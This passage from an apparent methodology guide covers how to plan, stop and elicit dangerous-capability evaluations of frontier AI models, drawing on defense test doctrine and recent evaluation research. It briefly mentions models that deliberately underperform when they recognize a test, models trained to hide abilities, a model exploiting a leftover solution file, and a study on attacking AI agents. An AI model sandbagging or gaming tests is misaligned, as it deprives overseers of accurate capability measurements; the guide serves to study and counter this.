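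Evaluators can reduce the risk by including a term for each pair of conditions that might reinforce each other, and by running a few attempts in a scenario whose result they have already predicted. They should be most reluctant to rely on a prediction for the scenario they consider most dangerous, because its result matters most and often depends on several advantages at once.

### Borrowing from older models

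The council wanted the Pentagon to keep an archive of test data so that testers could check such assumptions against earlier systems. AI evaluators have a similar record in the scores of earlier models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two factors explained more than 90 percent of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. Scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted a model's other results with a median error of 3.9 points, and the choice of benchmarks mattered far more than their number.

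Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found much less encouraging results in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 ways of estimating a model's full benchmark score from 50 questions, using other models' results to fill in the rest. When the new model resembled the old ones, the best method had an average error of 2.7 points, compared with 4.8 points for averaging 50 random questions. When they used the weaker half of the models to predict the scores of the top 30 percent, the same method's error grew to 12.8 points, while the random sample's error hardly changed, at 4.6.

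The two papers' results differ partly because Zhang and colleagues tested a larger extrapolation, removing every model of middling ability. In a further test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 newly released models using only earlier models, and five known scores still gave a median error of 4.8 points for the typical model. But those predictions could draw on recent predecessors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions were better when the data included recent models, and unreliable for a model with an unusual profile of abilities. A median error also doesn't show how large the errors were in the worst half of the predictions.

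Evaluating a frontier model is closer to the harder case, because the model might do something its predecessors couldn't, and few earlier models have results on private tests of dangerous capabilities. Accuracy can also vary a lot between sets of tasks. *HSPR* (2026), which proposes its own method of estimating a coding agent's full score from a few tasks, reports that an existing method was off by about 1 point on one set of tasks and by 7.7 points on another.

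Older results can still help without requiring evaluators to trust the prediction. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that predicts a new model's missing answers from other models' results, then corrects the total using its errors on the questions the new model did answer. It beat the random sample on 18 of 19 benchmarks even for stronger models, though it reduced the error by only about 13 percent on average. Doubling the number of random questions did better than any of the methods.

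A team can also use the predictions to decide what to test next. If it predicts from earlier models' scores that a new model will solve 20 percent of a set of chemical tasks, and the model solves 50 percent, the gap is a reason to spend the next day on chemistry.

### Where to put the runs

Testers can have plenty of runs and still distribute them badly across test conditions. In DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013), a memorandum to the armed services' test commands, the Pentagon's test director objected to testers justifying the size of their tests by the statistical power to detect a change in one overall average, much as the Army did for the Longbow Apache. That calculation doesn't take into account the conditions of each run, so a flawed test gets the same score as a good one with the same number of runs.

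With error rates of 10 percent, 60 attempts are enough to distinguish a success rate of 66 percent from a fixed cutoff of 50 percent. If the team makes half of those attempts with basic tools and half with better ones, it can reliably detect the effect of the better tools only if they raise the success rate from 50 percent to at least about 81 percent. A team that reports only the 66 percent figure may not realize how little it can learn about what affects the result.

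The placement of runs can also make two explanations impossible to separate. The memorandum gives the example of a test with large targets at long range and small targets at short range, which makes it impossible to tell whether size or distance made the difference. A model evaluation has the same flaw if experts get the full set of tools and novices get only a chat window. Evaluators can avoid this by giving each set of tools to half of each group. This design also uses runs more efficiently, because the same 60 attempts can compare two skill levels, two sets of tools and two time limits, with 30 attempts on each side of every comparison. Evaluators can compare elicitation options in the same way.

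The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) still repeats the principle after the memorandum, stating that a good design depends on which points testers choose and how those points relate to each other, as well as how many there are.

### Coverage or the worst case

The memorandum also addresses whether to test only the most stressing cases, a choice that matters more to AI evaluators than to the Pentagon. A tester who mainly wants to find problems might do this, but DOT&E calls it "a risky approach to operational testing". Such a test may well find problems, but because the hard conditions all occur together, the tester can't tell which of them caused a failure or how the system would perform under other conditions. The director preferred designs that show how a system performs across the full range of conditions in which it will operate.

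Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can reply that they are looking for the worst case, and that they learn almost nothing about it from a run in a setting where the model is unlikely to succeed.

The reply is stronger than it first appears, because worst-case tests of weapons and models change conditions in opposite directions. A weapon tester adds smoke, jamming and tired crews to make the system fail, while an evaluator gives the model the best tools, the longest runs and no safeguards to help it succeed. A model that fails a dangerous task with all those advantages will probably fail with fewer of them, so one well-chosen setting can support a conclusion about many others. A weapon that works in the harshest conditions will probably work in milder ones too, but if it fails in the harshest conditions, the tester is left with the confusion the director described.

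However, two of the director's objections still hold. One is that a success in the most favorable setting doesn't settle what a developer should do. Suppose a model completes a harmful task when an expert guides it through a custom scaffold. If the developer's threshold concerns help to novices, the evaluators still need runs that change one advantage at a time to find out whether the model has crossed it.

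Evaluators may also be wrong about which setting is the most favorable. A new model can do worse with an elaborate scaffold than with a simple one. A model may also help a novice more than an expert, because the expert already knows most of what it has to offer.

How much a team should concentrate its tests on one scenario depends on how confident it is in that choice. The council describes eight tests that could be split evenly among the desert, the tropics, the Arctic and the mountains, or split with five in the desert and one in each of the others, but it doesn't say which is better. For an AI model, suppose a dangerous ability appears in only one of four scenarios, and the model succeeds on 30 percent of attempts there. With two attempts in each scenario, the team has a 51 percent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.7²). With five attempts in its favored scenario and one in each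 of the others, it has an 83 percent chance if the ability is in the favored scenario and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. Concentrating is better if the team is more than about 39 percent sure of its guess. A random guess would be right 25 percent of the time, so the team needs to know only a little more than chance to justify favoring one scenario.

For teams with little idea where to look, the memorandum suggests combinatorial designs, which software testers use to find faults by covering every pair of conditions in as few runs as possible. With four domains, three skill levels and three sets of tools, 12 runs cover every pair, while testing every full combination takes 36. But these designs suit systems that always respond the same way to the same input, and a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time will usually fail a single attempt. Also, if an ability requires one particular combination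 of all three conditions, there is a two in three chance that the 12 runs don't include it.

A reasonable compromise is to put most of the runs into the setting the team thinks most dangerous and keep a substantial minority for the rest. In the earlier example, the 60 cyber runs cover nine settings, one for each combination of three skill levels and three sets of tools. An even spread gives each setting six or seven runs, and seven failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of 35 percent. If 36 runs go to the most dangerous setting and three to each of the other eight, a model that fails all 36 has a success rate there of at most 8 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Three failures are weak evidence about any one of the other settings. But if the model can succeed 30 percent of the time in one of them, the team has about a two in three chance of seeing a success, which would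 be a reason to move the remaining runs there.

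## Screening first and deciding when to stop

A team can respond to a surprising result only if it has test runs left. Testing in stages keeps some in reserve. Evaluators finish preparing before access begins, run quick automated tests on the first day, and then use slower expert testing in the domains where the model's capability is still uncertain.

The AI Security Institute was piloting a staged testing system in 2024. The first stage was automated tests across many areas, which took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. If these showed a relevant rise in capability over the best earlier models, the institute added custom elicitation and some expert red-teaming, which took another one to two weeks. A large jump led to full red-teaming and sometimes an uplift study, which could take several weeks. The whole sequence could take more than a month,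 but the institute later had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

The institute decided whether to test further by comparing a model with earlier ones, so a series of small rises might never lead to more testing. Evaluators should also compare each screening result with the capability threshold itself.

### Work to finish before access begins

Before it connects the new model, the institute writes, reviews and approves its experiments and drafts the report. The plan covers the tasks, the scoring, the comparison models and the kinds of claims the results could support. Only the final prompts and tool settings are left undecided. This saves time in the access window and makes it harder to choose a scoring rule to fit the result.

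Evaluators can also run every test on older models in advance to get baseline scores, expose bugs and identify tasks that are too easy to be useful. These runs can also help show how often quick tests miss what slower ones would find, which the institute considers an open question. A team can run both kinds of test and count the disagreements, but even if the quick tests caught ten out of ten dangerous abilities, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent.

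The institute also considered doing most of the testing on a "proxy", an earlier model that resembles the one due for release, but hadn't settled how similar the two had to be.

### What a small screening test measures

The National Research Council recommended small screening tests because planners need facts that they often can't get from related systems or developmental tests. A few realistic trials can show how much results vary within and between scenarios, what each trial costs, and roughly how much the new system differs from the old one. They can also expose flaws in the system and the measurements. DOT&E's *Scientific Test and Analysis Techniques* calls for screening experiments in test plans so that testers don't overlook a condition that strongly affects performance.

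A screening test might consist of three attempts at each of ten tasks. The results help the team decide whether to add new tasks or repeat the existing ones more times. The team can also correct its budget once it knows how long transcripts take to read. An expert who planned to read 180 transcripts at 30 minutes each will have time for only 120 if they take 45 minutes. Reading the first few transcripts may also reveal a missing file, an expired password or a grader that rejects correct answers in an unusual format.

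Some tests don't work well at a small scale. The council's example is a regional radar system, which needs many users and pieces of equipment. Similarly, an uplift study with four participants shows whether people understand the instructions, but it shows almost nothing about uplift.

*A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) cites a textbook recommendation to spend no more than 25 percent of test resources on the first experiment. For the illustrative team with 90 person-days, the limit would be about 22 person-days.

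### "Similarly safe" models

Screening results can also determine whether outside evaluators test a model at all. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* exempts a developer from appointing them if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, and the new model must meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
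2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, behavior or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

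The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. An older model can therefore qualify without that assessment, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped, which is a long time for a model that is already public.

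The benchmark condition is sensible, since a model that is no more capable than a safe one is probably safe too. But a small benchmark can't show that a difference is negligible. If two models each score about 50 percent on 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is up to 7 points, though the Code does require a safety margin for measurement errors. Small increases can also accumulate. If each new model scores 2 points above the last, the fifth successor is 10 points above the original, so developers should keep comparing new models with the original reference.

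The benchmarks are another weakness. The JRC, the European Commission's research center, says safety benchmarks for general-purpose models are still in development and proposes using them together with capability measures. An outside evaluator with any access to a "similarly safe" model could run a few difficult private tasks on it and on the reference model.

### How a screen can miss danger

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. If the reference model and the new one both score 96 percent, they meet the Code's benchmark condition, but the new model could be far more capable on harder problems. Evaluators can prepare for this before access begins by removing tasks that older models nearly always solve and adding ones they usually fail. If every model scores zero, the test is too hard to show differences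 between them. The AI Security Institute suggests using partial credit or smaller subtasks for such tests.

Refusals can also make a capable model look weak, as they did in OpenAI's test of Astra's practical laboratory knowledge. A model's success rate on the questions it answers isn't enough to establish its capability, because the refused questions may be the most dangerous ones. The best check is to repeat those questions with a helpful-only model. Evaluators should also read some of the answers that an automated grader marked wrong, because the model may have avoided the question with a vague reply.

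Broken tools cause failures unrelated to the model's ability. If a model would succeed 30 percent of the time but the scaffold ruins three attempts in ten, its measured success rate drops to 21 percent, and the chance of eight failures in a row rises from 6 to 15 percent. Before testing the new model, the team can run a known correct solution through the whole system to confirm that it is scored as a success. The team can also rerun an older model on tasks it used to solve. The National Research Council recommends agreeing in advance on what counts as a valid trial and how to handle interrupted ones. Without such a rule, evaluators may rerun the broken attempts that looked promising and count the rest as failures.

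Screens usually involve little elicitation, so a low score may reflect a poor prompt or too little time. To check, evaluators can rerun a few tasks the model nearly solved, using better tools and longer runs. If success rises from 10 to 40 percent, the original result was only a lower bound, and the domain needs more work. The institute keeps the tasks it uses to improve prompts separate from those it uses for scoring, because otherwise the improvement might apply only to the practiced tasks. None of these checks reliably catches a model that deliberately performs badly when it recognizes a test.

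### Stopping after eight failures

Sequential testing lets evaluators decide after each result whether to continue. Wojton and colleagues trace it to a Navy captain who, during the Second World War, wanted a rule, set in advance, for ending anti-aircraft gunnery trials early. The statistician Abraham Wald devised one in 1943, and the government considered it useful enough to keep secret for a time.

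Suppose a team would treat a 5 percent success rate on a task as low and a 30 percent rate as high, and accepts a 10 percent chance of error in either direction. A fixed test needs 16 attempts, with three or more successes counting as high. Wald's test instead compares how well the two rates explain the results so far. RAC, the Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center, sets out the formulas in *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing*. After s successes and f failures, the likelihood ratio is

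ratio = (0.30/0.05)ˢ × (0.70/0.95)ᶠ

Each success multiplies the ratio by 6, and each failure multiplies it by about 0.74. With α as the false alarm rate and β as the miss rate, the team stops and concludes "high" when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, which is 9. It concludes "low" when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), which is 1/9. Eight straight failures lower the ratio to 0.087, just below 1/9. Two successes alone raise it to 36, and two successes with up to four failures still raise it above 9.

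| Successes so far | Conclude "high" if reached by attempt | Conclude "low" if unchanged at attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 8 |
| 1 | – | 15 |
| 2 | 6 | 21 |
| 3 | 13 | 28 |

These limits meet the chosen error rates only approximately, as the Census Bureau's *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials* also notes. Here the approximation errs on the safe side. Adding up the possible sequences gives a false alarm rate of about 5 percent and a miss rate of about 8 percent.

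The test takes about 11 attempts on average if the true rate is 5 percent and about 8 if it is 30 percent. If the rate is 15 percent, which neither hypothesis fits well, the average is 13, and the test has a 23 percent chance of running past 16 attempts.

A "low" result means only that a 5 percent success rate fits the data much better than a 30 percent rate does. A model with a 15 percent success rate has a 27 percent chance of failing its first eight attempts, so eight failures justify moving an expert to another task for now, but they don't prove that the model can't do this one.

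### Why unplanned looks raise the error rate

Stopping a test early is safe only if its limits were designed for that. Suppose the team has planned the fixed test, which clears the model if no more than two of 16 attempts succeed. After eight attempts, someone sees one success, notices that this is the same rate as two in 16, and stops the test. A team that clears the model whenever it has seen at most one success by then, and otherwise finishes the test, will clear a model with a 30 percent success rate 27 percent of the time, instead of 10 percent. The error rate rises because a dangerous model has two chances to look safe, and the first depends more on luck because it is based on only eight attempts.

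Peeking also produces false alarms. If evaluators compare two equally capable models at a 5 percent false alarm rate and check at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a method from clinical trials that applies the same stricter threshold at every planned look, about 1.6 percent for five looks. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that ordinary confidence intervals may also fail when an evaluator keeps watching them and lets the data determine when to stop. "Anytime-valid" intervals stay reliable whenever the evaluator stops, but they are usually wider.

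*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) takes a Bayesian approach, in which the conclusion depends on the data and the prior assumptions, not on the reason for stopping. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but a developer also wants to know how often the method gives a wrong answer. In one of the paper's simulations, nominal 94 percent intervals contained the true value only about 80 percent of the time, which Pilditch attributes to the limited data.

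Pilditch's tool, built at the AI Security Institute, stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. Across nine trial settings with about 2,000 planned attempts each, it would have removed 57 to 97 percent of the attempts and changed the average score by 0.6 points. However, the largest saving left 54 attempts for 200 items, so at least 146 items were never tried. One of those could be the dangerous task the model can do, even though skipping them hardly affects the average. The tool stops less readily when the measured success rate falls below 1 percent, because rare successes may not have appeared yet. None of the nine settings scored low enough to activate this safeguard, so Pilditch tested it separately.

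### Sequential tests on a real schedule

Defense testers seldom use sequential methods. The National Research Council cites the difficulty of scheduling soldiers and test ranges and of analyzing results quickly. Wojton and colleagues add that official plans often fix the number of runs early, that scoring a run can take longer than the time before the next one starts, and that the parties may disagree about how a run went.

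Slow scoring is the most serious of these problems for model evaluators. A model can finish 30 attempts overnight, before an expert has read eight transcripts. If expert time is the limiting resource, the team can run all 16 attempts at once and have the expert read the transcripts in random order, stopping when the rule allows. At half an hour per transcript, this saves two and a half to four hours of expert time per task on average, though it saves no computing. The order has to be random because attempts that finish quickly may differ from those that run long.

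The council also suggests working in batches, such as running 40 trials and evaluating them before deciding whether to run 40 more. A smaller version works well for the 5 and 30 percent example. The team runs eight attempts, then stops and concludes "low" if none succeed or "high" if at least two do. If exactly one succeeds, it runs nine more and concludes "high" if at least two of the nine succeed, and "low" otherwise. The false alarm rate is 8 percent and the miss rate is just under 10 percent.

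| Plan | Average attempts at a true rate of 5% | At 15% | At 30% | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Decision after every attempt | 11 | 13 | 8 | No limit |
| Two batches | 11 | 11 | 10 | 17 |

The two-batch plan is probably the best choice for a small team, because it needs at most two decisions and has a known maximum length. Wojton and colleagues cite a military handbook's advice to schedule for the longest a sequential test could last, not its expected length. Evaluators should do the same and decide beforehand how to use any time saved. A team that prefers to decide after every attempt can set a cap of 16 attempts and treat an unresolved result as a reason for expert work, not as a pass.

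*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) points out that the time saved by stopping early also depends on how clear the answer is. A team that counts on finishing early in every domain will run short of time in those where the model is closest to the threshold.

### When a new checkpoint arrives midway

A sequential test assumes that the model stays the same. If a developer replaces the checkpoint after five failures and the new one fails three times, the eight failures come from two different models, so the team has to restart the count.

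It needn't repeat everything, though. The Code of Practice lets developers reuse parts of an earlier assessment that still fit the risk, but calls for an update when a model's abilities change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing per answer. DOT&E similarly asks testers who reuse earlier data to state what they are carrying forward and what they still have to test. Neither document says how to handle a checkpoint that changes during a two-week evaluation, so these rules are an adaptation:

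| What changed | Tests to repeat | Results to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training or filters | Safeguard tests and a few capability tasks | Capability results from the helpful-only model |
| Further training that could add skills | A fixed comparison set, results near a threshold, and "low" results in severe domains | Successes, as warnings |
| Tools, context length or computing per answer | Agent tasks and other tests that use the new feature | Results from tests that the change doesn't affect |
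| The developer can't or won't say | The same tests as for further training, plus safeguard tests | Successes, as warnings |

If the first checkpoint completed a dangerous task, its successor probably can too, and if the successor fails, it may only be refusing more often. A failure by the first checkpoint is much weaker evidence that the successor can't do the task, because the extra training may have added the missing skill.

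The comparison set should consist mainly of tasks that the first checkpoint solved about half the time, since those leave room for scores to move in either direction. The set will reveal only large changes. With two attempts at each of 20 tasks, and assuming the attempts are independent, a team can reliably detect a rise from 50 percent to about 77 percent, but not to 60 percent. Evaluators should therefore repeat any result close to a threshold even if the comparison set shows no change.

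The team also has to reserve enough time to repeat tests if a new checkpoint arrives. Suppose the repeats would take 15 of its 90 person-days, and the team thinks a new checkpoint is 60 percent likely. The team should reserve all 15 person-days, because reserving only the expected value of 9 would leave the repeats unfinished if the checkpoint arrived. Six people would need about three days for the repeats, so if no new checkpoint has arrived when three days of testing remain, the team can use the reserve on the domain that is still most uncertain. If a checkpoint arrives after that, the team can run the safeguard tests and as much of the comparison set as time allows, and record which version produced each result.

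## How much effort to put into elicitation

The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that its simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have seen every model fail, including those that could finish with a larger budget. This is under-elicitation, in which a weak test setup makes a model score below its actual capability.

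A model can fail a test it could pass because it refuses, misreads the instructions or lacks a tool. Its score is usually a lower bound on what it can do, and better elicitation raises the score. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there will always be some further way to improve a score, and treats the right amount of effort as an open question.

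*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) gives an early estimate of how much elicitation matters. It reviews published techniques and estimates how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, so people who can't afford to train a frontier model could still improve one.

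METR (2024) then measured the effect of such enhancements on a set of agent tasks. Two general question-answering benchmarks made up 40 percent of the set, and only two tasks came from the hacking site HackTheBox, both rated "Very Easy". The study was therefore better suited to measuring gains in general ability than in dangerous skills. Both studies also used models far weaker than today's, so their numbers are a poor guide to what elicitation adds now.

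### Seven methods and their costs

The table lists the main methods, ordered roughly from least to most time required. The person-days are rough estimates that assume one domain and a team that prepared its software before access began.

| Method | Access needed | Person-days | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing refusals and tool errors | Queries and full transcripts | 1 to 3 | Engineer and domain expert |
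| Better prompts | Queries | 1 to 4 | Domain expert with experience of language models |
| Larger token budgets | Long runs and a high rate limit | Under 1, plus machine time | Engineer |
| Best of several attempts | A high rate limit | Under 1, plus grading | Engineer |
| Purpose-built scaffold | Queries and tool use | 5 to 20 | Software engineer and domain expert |
| Helpful-only model | A separate version from the developer | 1 to 2 | Engineer |
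| Fine-tuning | A fine-tuning service or the model's weights | 5 to 15 | Machine learning engineer and domain expert |

In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) distinguishes spurious failures, such as tool crashes, from real ones, such as bad planning. If a tool crashes, evaluators can fix it and rerun the task, even during the scored test, or count the run as a success to be cautious. If the model plans badly, they can try to improve its planning on practice tasks, but they shouldn't correct it once scoring begins.

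*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the EU through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends reading transcripts of failed runs for formatting errors and subtle refusals. It also suggests comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores. A large gap may mean that the evaluators are testing a degraded version of the model, such as a compressed copy or one with a faulty conversation template. Transcripts can also reveal false successes, such as a model finding a solution file left in the test environment. How much these checks improve the results depends on how faulty the original setup was.

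A better prompt can ask the model to plan, divide the task into steps or check its work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a gain measured on the last model is weak evidence of the gain on the next. A day of trials on practice tasks is probably more informative than any published figure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises grading every model the same way but letting prompts differ when the aim is to learn what each model can do.

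**Larger token budgets** take little staff time, and researchers have measured their effect in detail. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were correct. Software summarized the older parts of long attempts so the model could continue past its context limit.

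| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
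| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks. The HealthBench result is more surprising, because a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, such as by running code. If so, written biology questions may gain less than cyber tasks, but evaluators would have to test this.

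In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, all ten models tested on 71 cyber tasks were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. Models solved about 8 percent of tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. At that rate, about 5.4 points per doubling, ten more points would take a budget of about 180 million tokens. Runs under the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so most of the expense comes from repeating them across many tasks.

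Longer tasks need larger token budgets. In cyber and software engineering, AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. Evaluators can use these figures to set a separate limit for each task. A single limit would cut off the longest tasks first, and those may be the most dangerous.

A run that hits its token limit might still have failed with a higher one. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached the limit on about 81 percent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but a much larger budget barely improved its success rate.

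Evaluators don't need a separate experiment to check whether more tokens help. They can run the tests once with a high token limit, then count how many runs would have succeeded under lower limits. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) considers this the most credible comparison because it uses the same completed runs for every limit. Success on Cybench rose with spending, but in a test of defensive investigation, the more expensive runs didn't reliably score higher. Agents there often kept searching after they had missed the key evidence. The results under lower limits are approximate because an agent that is told its budget may pace itself differently.

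The security company Irregular proposed choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost usually falls as the budget grows and then rises again, and AISI suggests looking for the lowest point. But this can make evaluators stop too early. Suppose 100 attempts cost $2 each under a low budget and produce 20 successes, or $10 per success. Under a higher budget they cost $6 each and produce 28 successes, or about $21 per success. Evaluators who chose the low budget would miss eight successes that an attacker might gladly pay for.

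McFadyen and colleagues let models submit new answers within a run and counted the run as a success if any answer was correct. This raised scores over the first answer alone by from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. Evaluators should give the model the feedback an attacker would have. If an attacker with five versions of a laboratory protocol can't tell which is right, counting the best of the five would overstate the danger.

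A team with a fixed token budget must also choose between one long run and several short ones. Several short runs helped most on question sets and least on tasks where the model builds on its earlier work in a computer environment.

*AgentXploit* (2026) tested systems that read AI agents' source code to find ways to attack them. Codex, a general coding agent, succeeded 38.4 percent of the time, and 45.8 percent with four times as many tokens. A scaffold built for the task, with one agent to find a line of attack and another to carry it out, reached 59.3 percent. With the same token limit as the scaffold, Codex reached 46.3 percent, so the scaffold added 13 points. The scaffold's developers ran the comparison, and they probably tuned their scaffold more carefully than they tuned Codex. Still, the result suggests that evaluators can't always make up for a poorly suited scaffold by using more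 tokens.

The main difficulty in using a helpful-only model is persuading the developer to supply it. The benefit depends on how often the ordinary model refuses. GPT-6 Astra refused about 27 percent of the questions on OpenAI's practical laboratory test, so answering them could have raised its score by at most about 27 percentage points. According to a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions in tests on biological, chemical and similar weapons, while OpenAI reported using them but didn't specify in which tests. The comparison found no mention of any elicitation method for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

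**Fine-tuning** needs examples of good answers. In biology or chemistry these may themselves be hazardous, so evaluators often have to train on safer tasks that need similar skills. Fine-tuning can work with very few examples. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used one correct demonstration to restore the full performance of models that a rival team had trained to hide their abilities. One example is unlikely to add as much to a model that is already trying, but a quick trial would show whether a larger effort is worthwhile.

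### Whose skill and budget to match

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025, Appendix 3.2) requires companies to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques and minimize the risk that a test understates what a model can do. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation ability of the misuse actors in the risk scenario and the way people will use the model. For example, a company that plans to sell a model inside a coding agent has to test it with an equivalent scaffold and tools.

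The Code doesn't specify how skilled or well funded those misuse actors are. AISI notes that they differ in elicitation skill, domain knowledge and access to compute. Evaluators can set all three for each threat model before testing. A novice might have an ordinary chat window and plain prompts, while a criminal group might have a custom scaffold and tens of thousands of dollars for compute. The AI Security Institute likewise plans more specialized elicitation when the concern is motivated and well-resourced attackers.

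A definition elsewhere in the Code, though not an elicitation standard, gives a sense of how large the second kind of effort could be. To set security requirements against model theft, the Code describes an outside group roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Ten people working for three months provide about 630 person-days, seven times the illustrative team's 90. The group's computing is easier to match than its staff time. At AISI's average cost, a tenth of the group's budget would buy about 10,000 runs of a cyber task.

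Evaluators can make up for some of the missing time with privileges that attackers lack. A helpful-only model saves the weeks an attacker might spend getting around refusals, and the developer can explain how to set up the tools. These privileges can also let evaluators get more out of the model than any attacker could. If the model falls well short of the threshold even with every advantage, that is strong evidence that weaker users won't reach it. If it passes, the team should rerun the test with only the advantages that the relevant attacker would have.

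For example, anyone can fine-tune a model with open weights, so evaluators of such a model have to fine-tune it to meet the Code's standard. The case for fine-tuning is weaker for a closed model whose users can't do it. But attackers keep their access for months or years after release, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that someone may discover a technique in that time for which the safeguards are too weak. Evaluators can leave some margin for this by using stronger elicitation than today's attackers can. Falling token prices are another reason for a margin, since elicitation that only a large group can afford today may soon be cheap.

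McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at low budgets are informative about people with few resources, and results at high budgets about those with many. One set of long runs provides both, so a team doesn't need separate tests for attackers with different resources. Measuring the effect of users' own skill does require separate tests with people of different abilities.

### Testing four options with 160 runs

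Evaluators rarely have time to try every combination of methods. Suppose a team can switch four options on or off: a new prompt, a larger token budget, a new scaffold and a helpful-only model. That makes 16 combinations. The obvious plan is to test the basic setup, then switch on one option at a time. With 160 runs, each of these five setups gets 32.

A fractional factorial design, a type of designed experiment, is a better plan. The defense sources don't discuss elicitation, so using the design here is an adaptation. The team tests only the eight combinations with an even number of options on: none, each of the six pairs, and all four. Each combination gets 20 runs, ideally one on each of the same 20 practice tasks. Every option is on in four combinations and off in the other four, so all 160 runs help measure each option.

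| | Eight combinations | One option at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per setup | 20 | 32 |
| Comparison for each option | 80 runs with 80 | 32 runs with 32 |
| Standard error near 50% success | 7.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Smallest reliable detection from 50% | rise to about 70% | rise to about 80% |

The last row uses the same 10 percent error rates as the Longbow Apache test. If the team switched on one option at a time, it would need 400 runs to compare 80 runs with each option on to 80 with it off.

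The design also reveals options that work only together, which a team would miss by trying them one at a time. Suppose the new scaffold and the larger budget raise success from 5 to 65 percent only when combined. The team would see about 13 successes in 20 in each of the two setups that include both, and about one in 20 in each of the other six.

The price of using only eight combinations is that some explanations become inseparable. An interaction is the extra effect of using two options together, beyond what each adds alone. The design mixes these interactions in pairs:

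- prompt and budget, with scaffold and helpful-only model
- prompt and scaffold, with budget and helpful-only model
- prompt and helpful-only model, with budget and scaffold

If the last pair shows a large effect, the team can't tell from the design alone which interaction caused it, or whether both did. In the example, the pattern across the setups suggests that the budget and scaffold are the likely cause. The team could check by testing the budget alone and the scaffold alone, with 20 runs each. Each option's own effect is also mixed with the interaction among the other three. That interaction is often small, but the team can't be sure it is for a new model.

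An option's effects can also cancel out, for instance if a new prompt helps in one scaffold and hurts in another. The team could then miss a useful combination by looking only at averages, so it should also look at the eight individual results. The best of the eight will look better partly by luck, so the team should test it in fresh practice runs before anyone relies on it.

### Practice tasks and when to stop

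The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning prompts on the same tasks used for scoring one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends setting aside two to five tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score, with no overlap. It says the number of tuning tasks usually matters more than the percentage.

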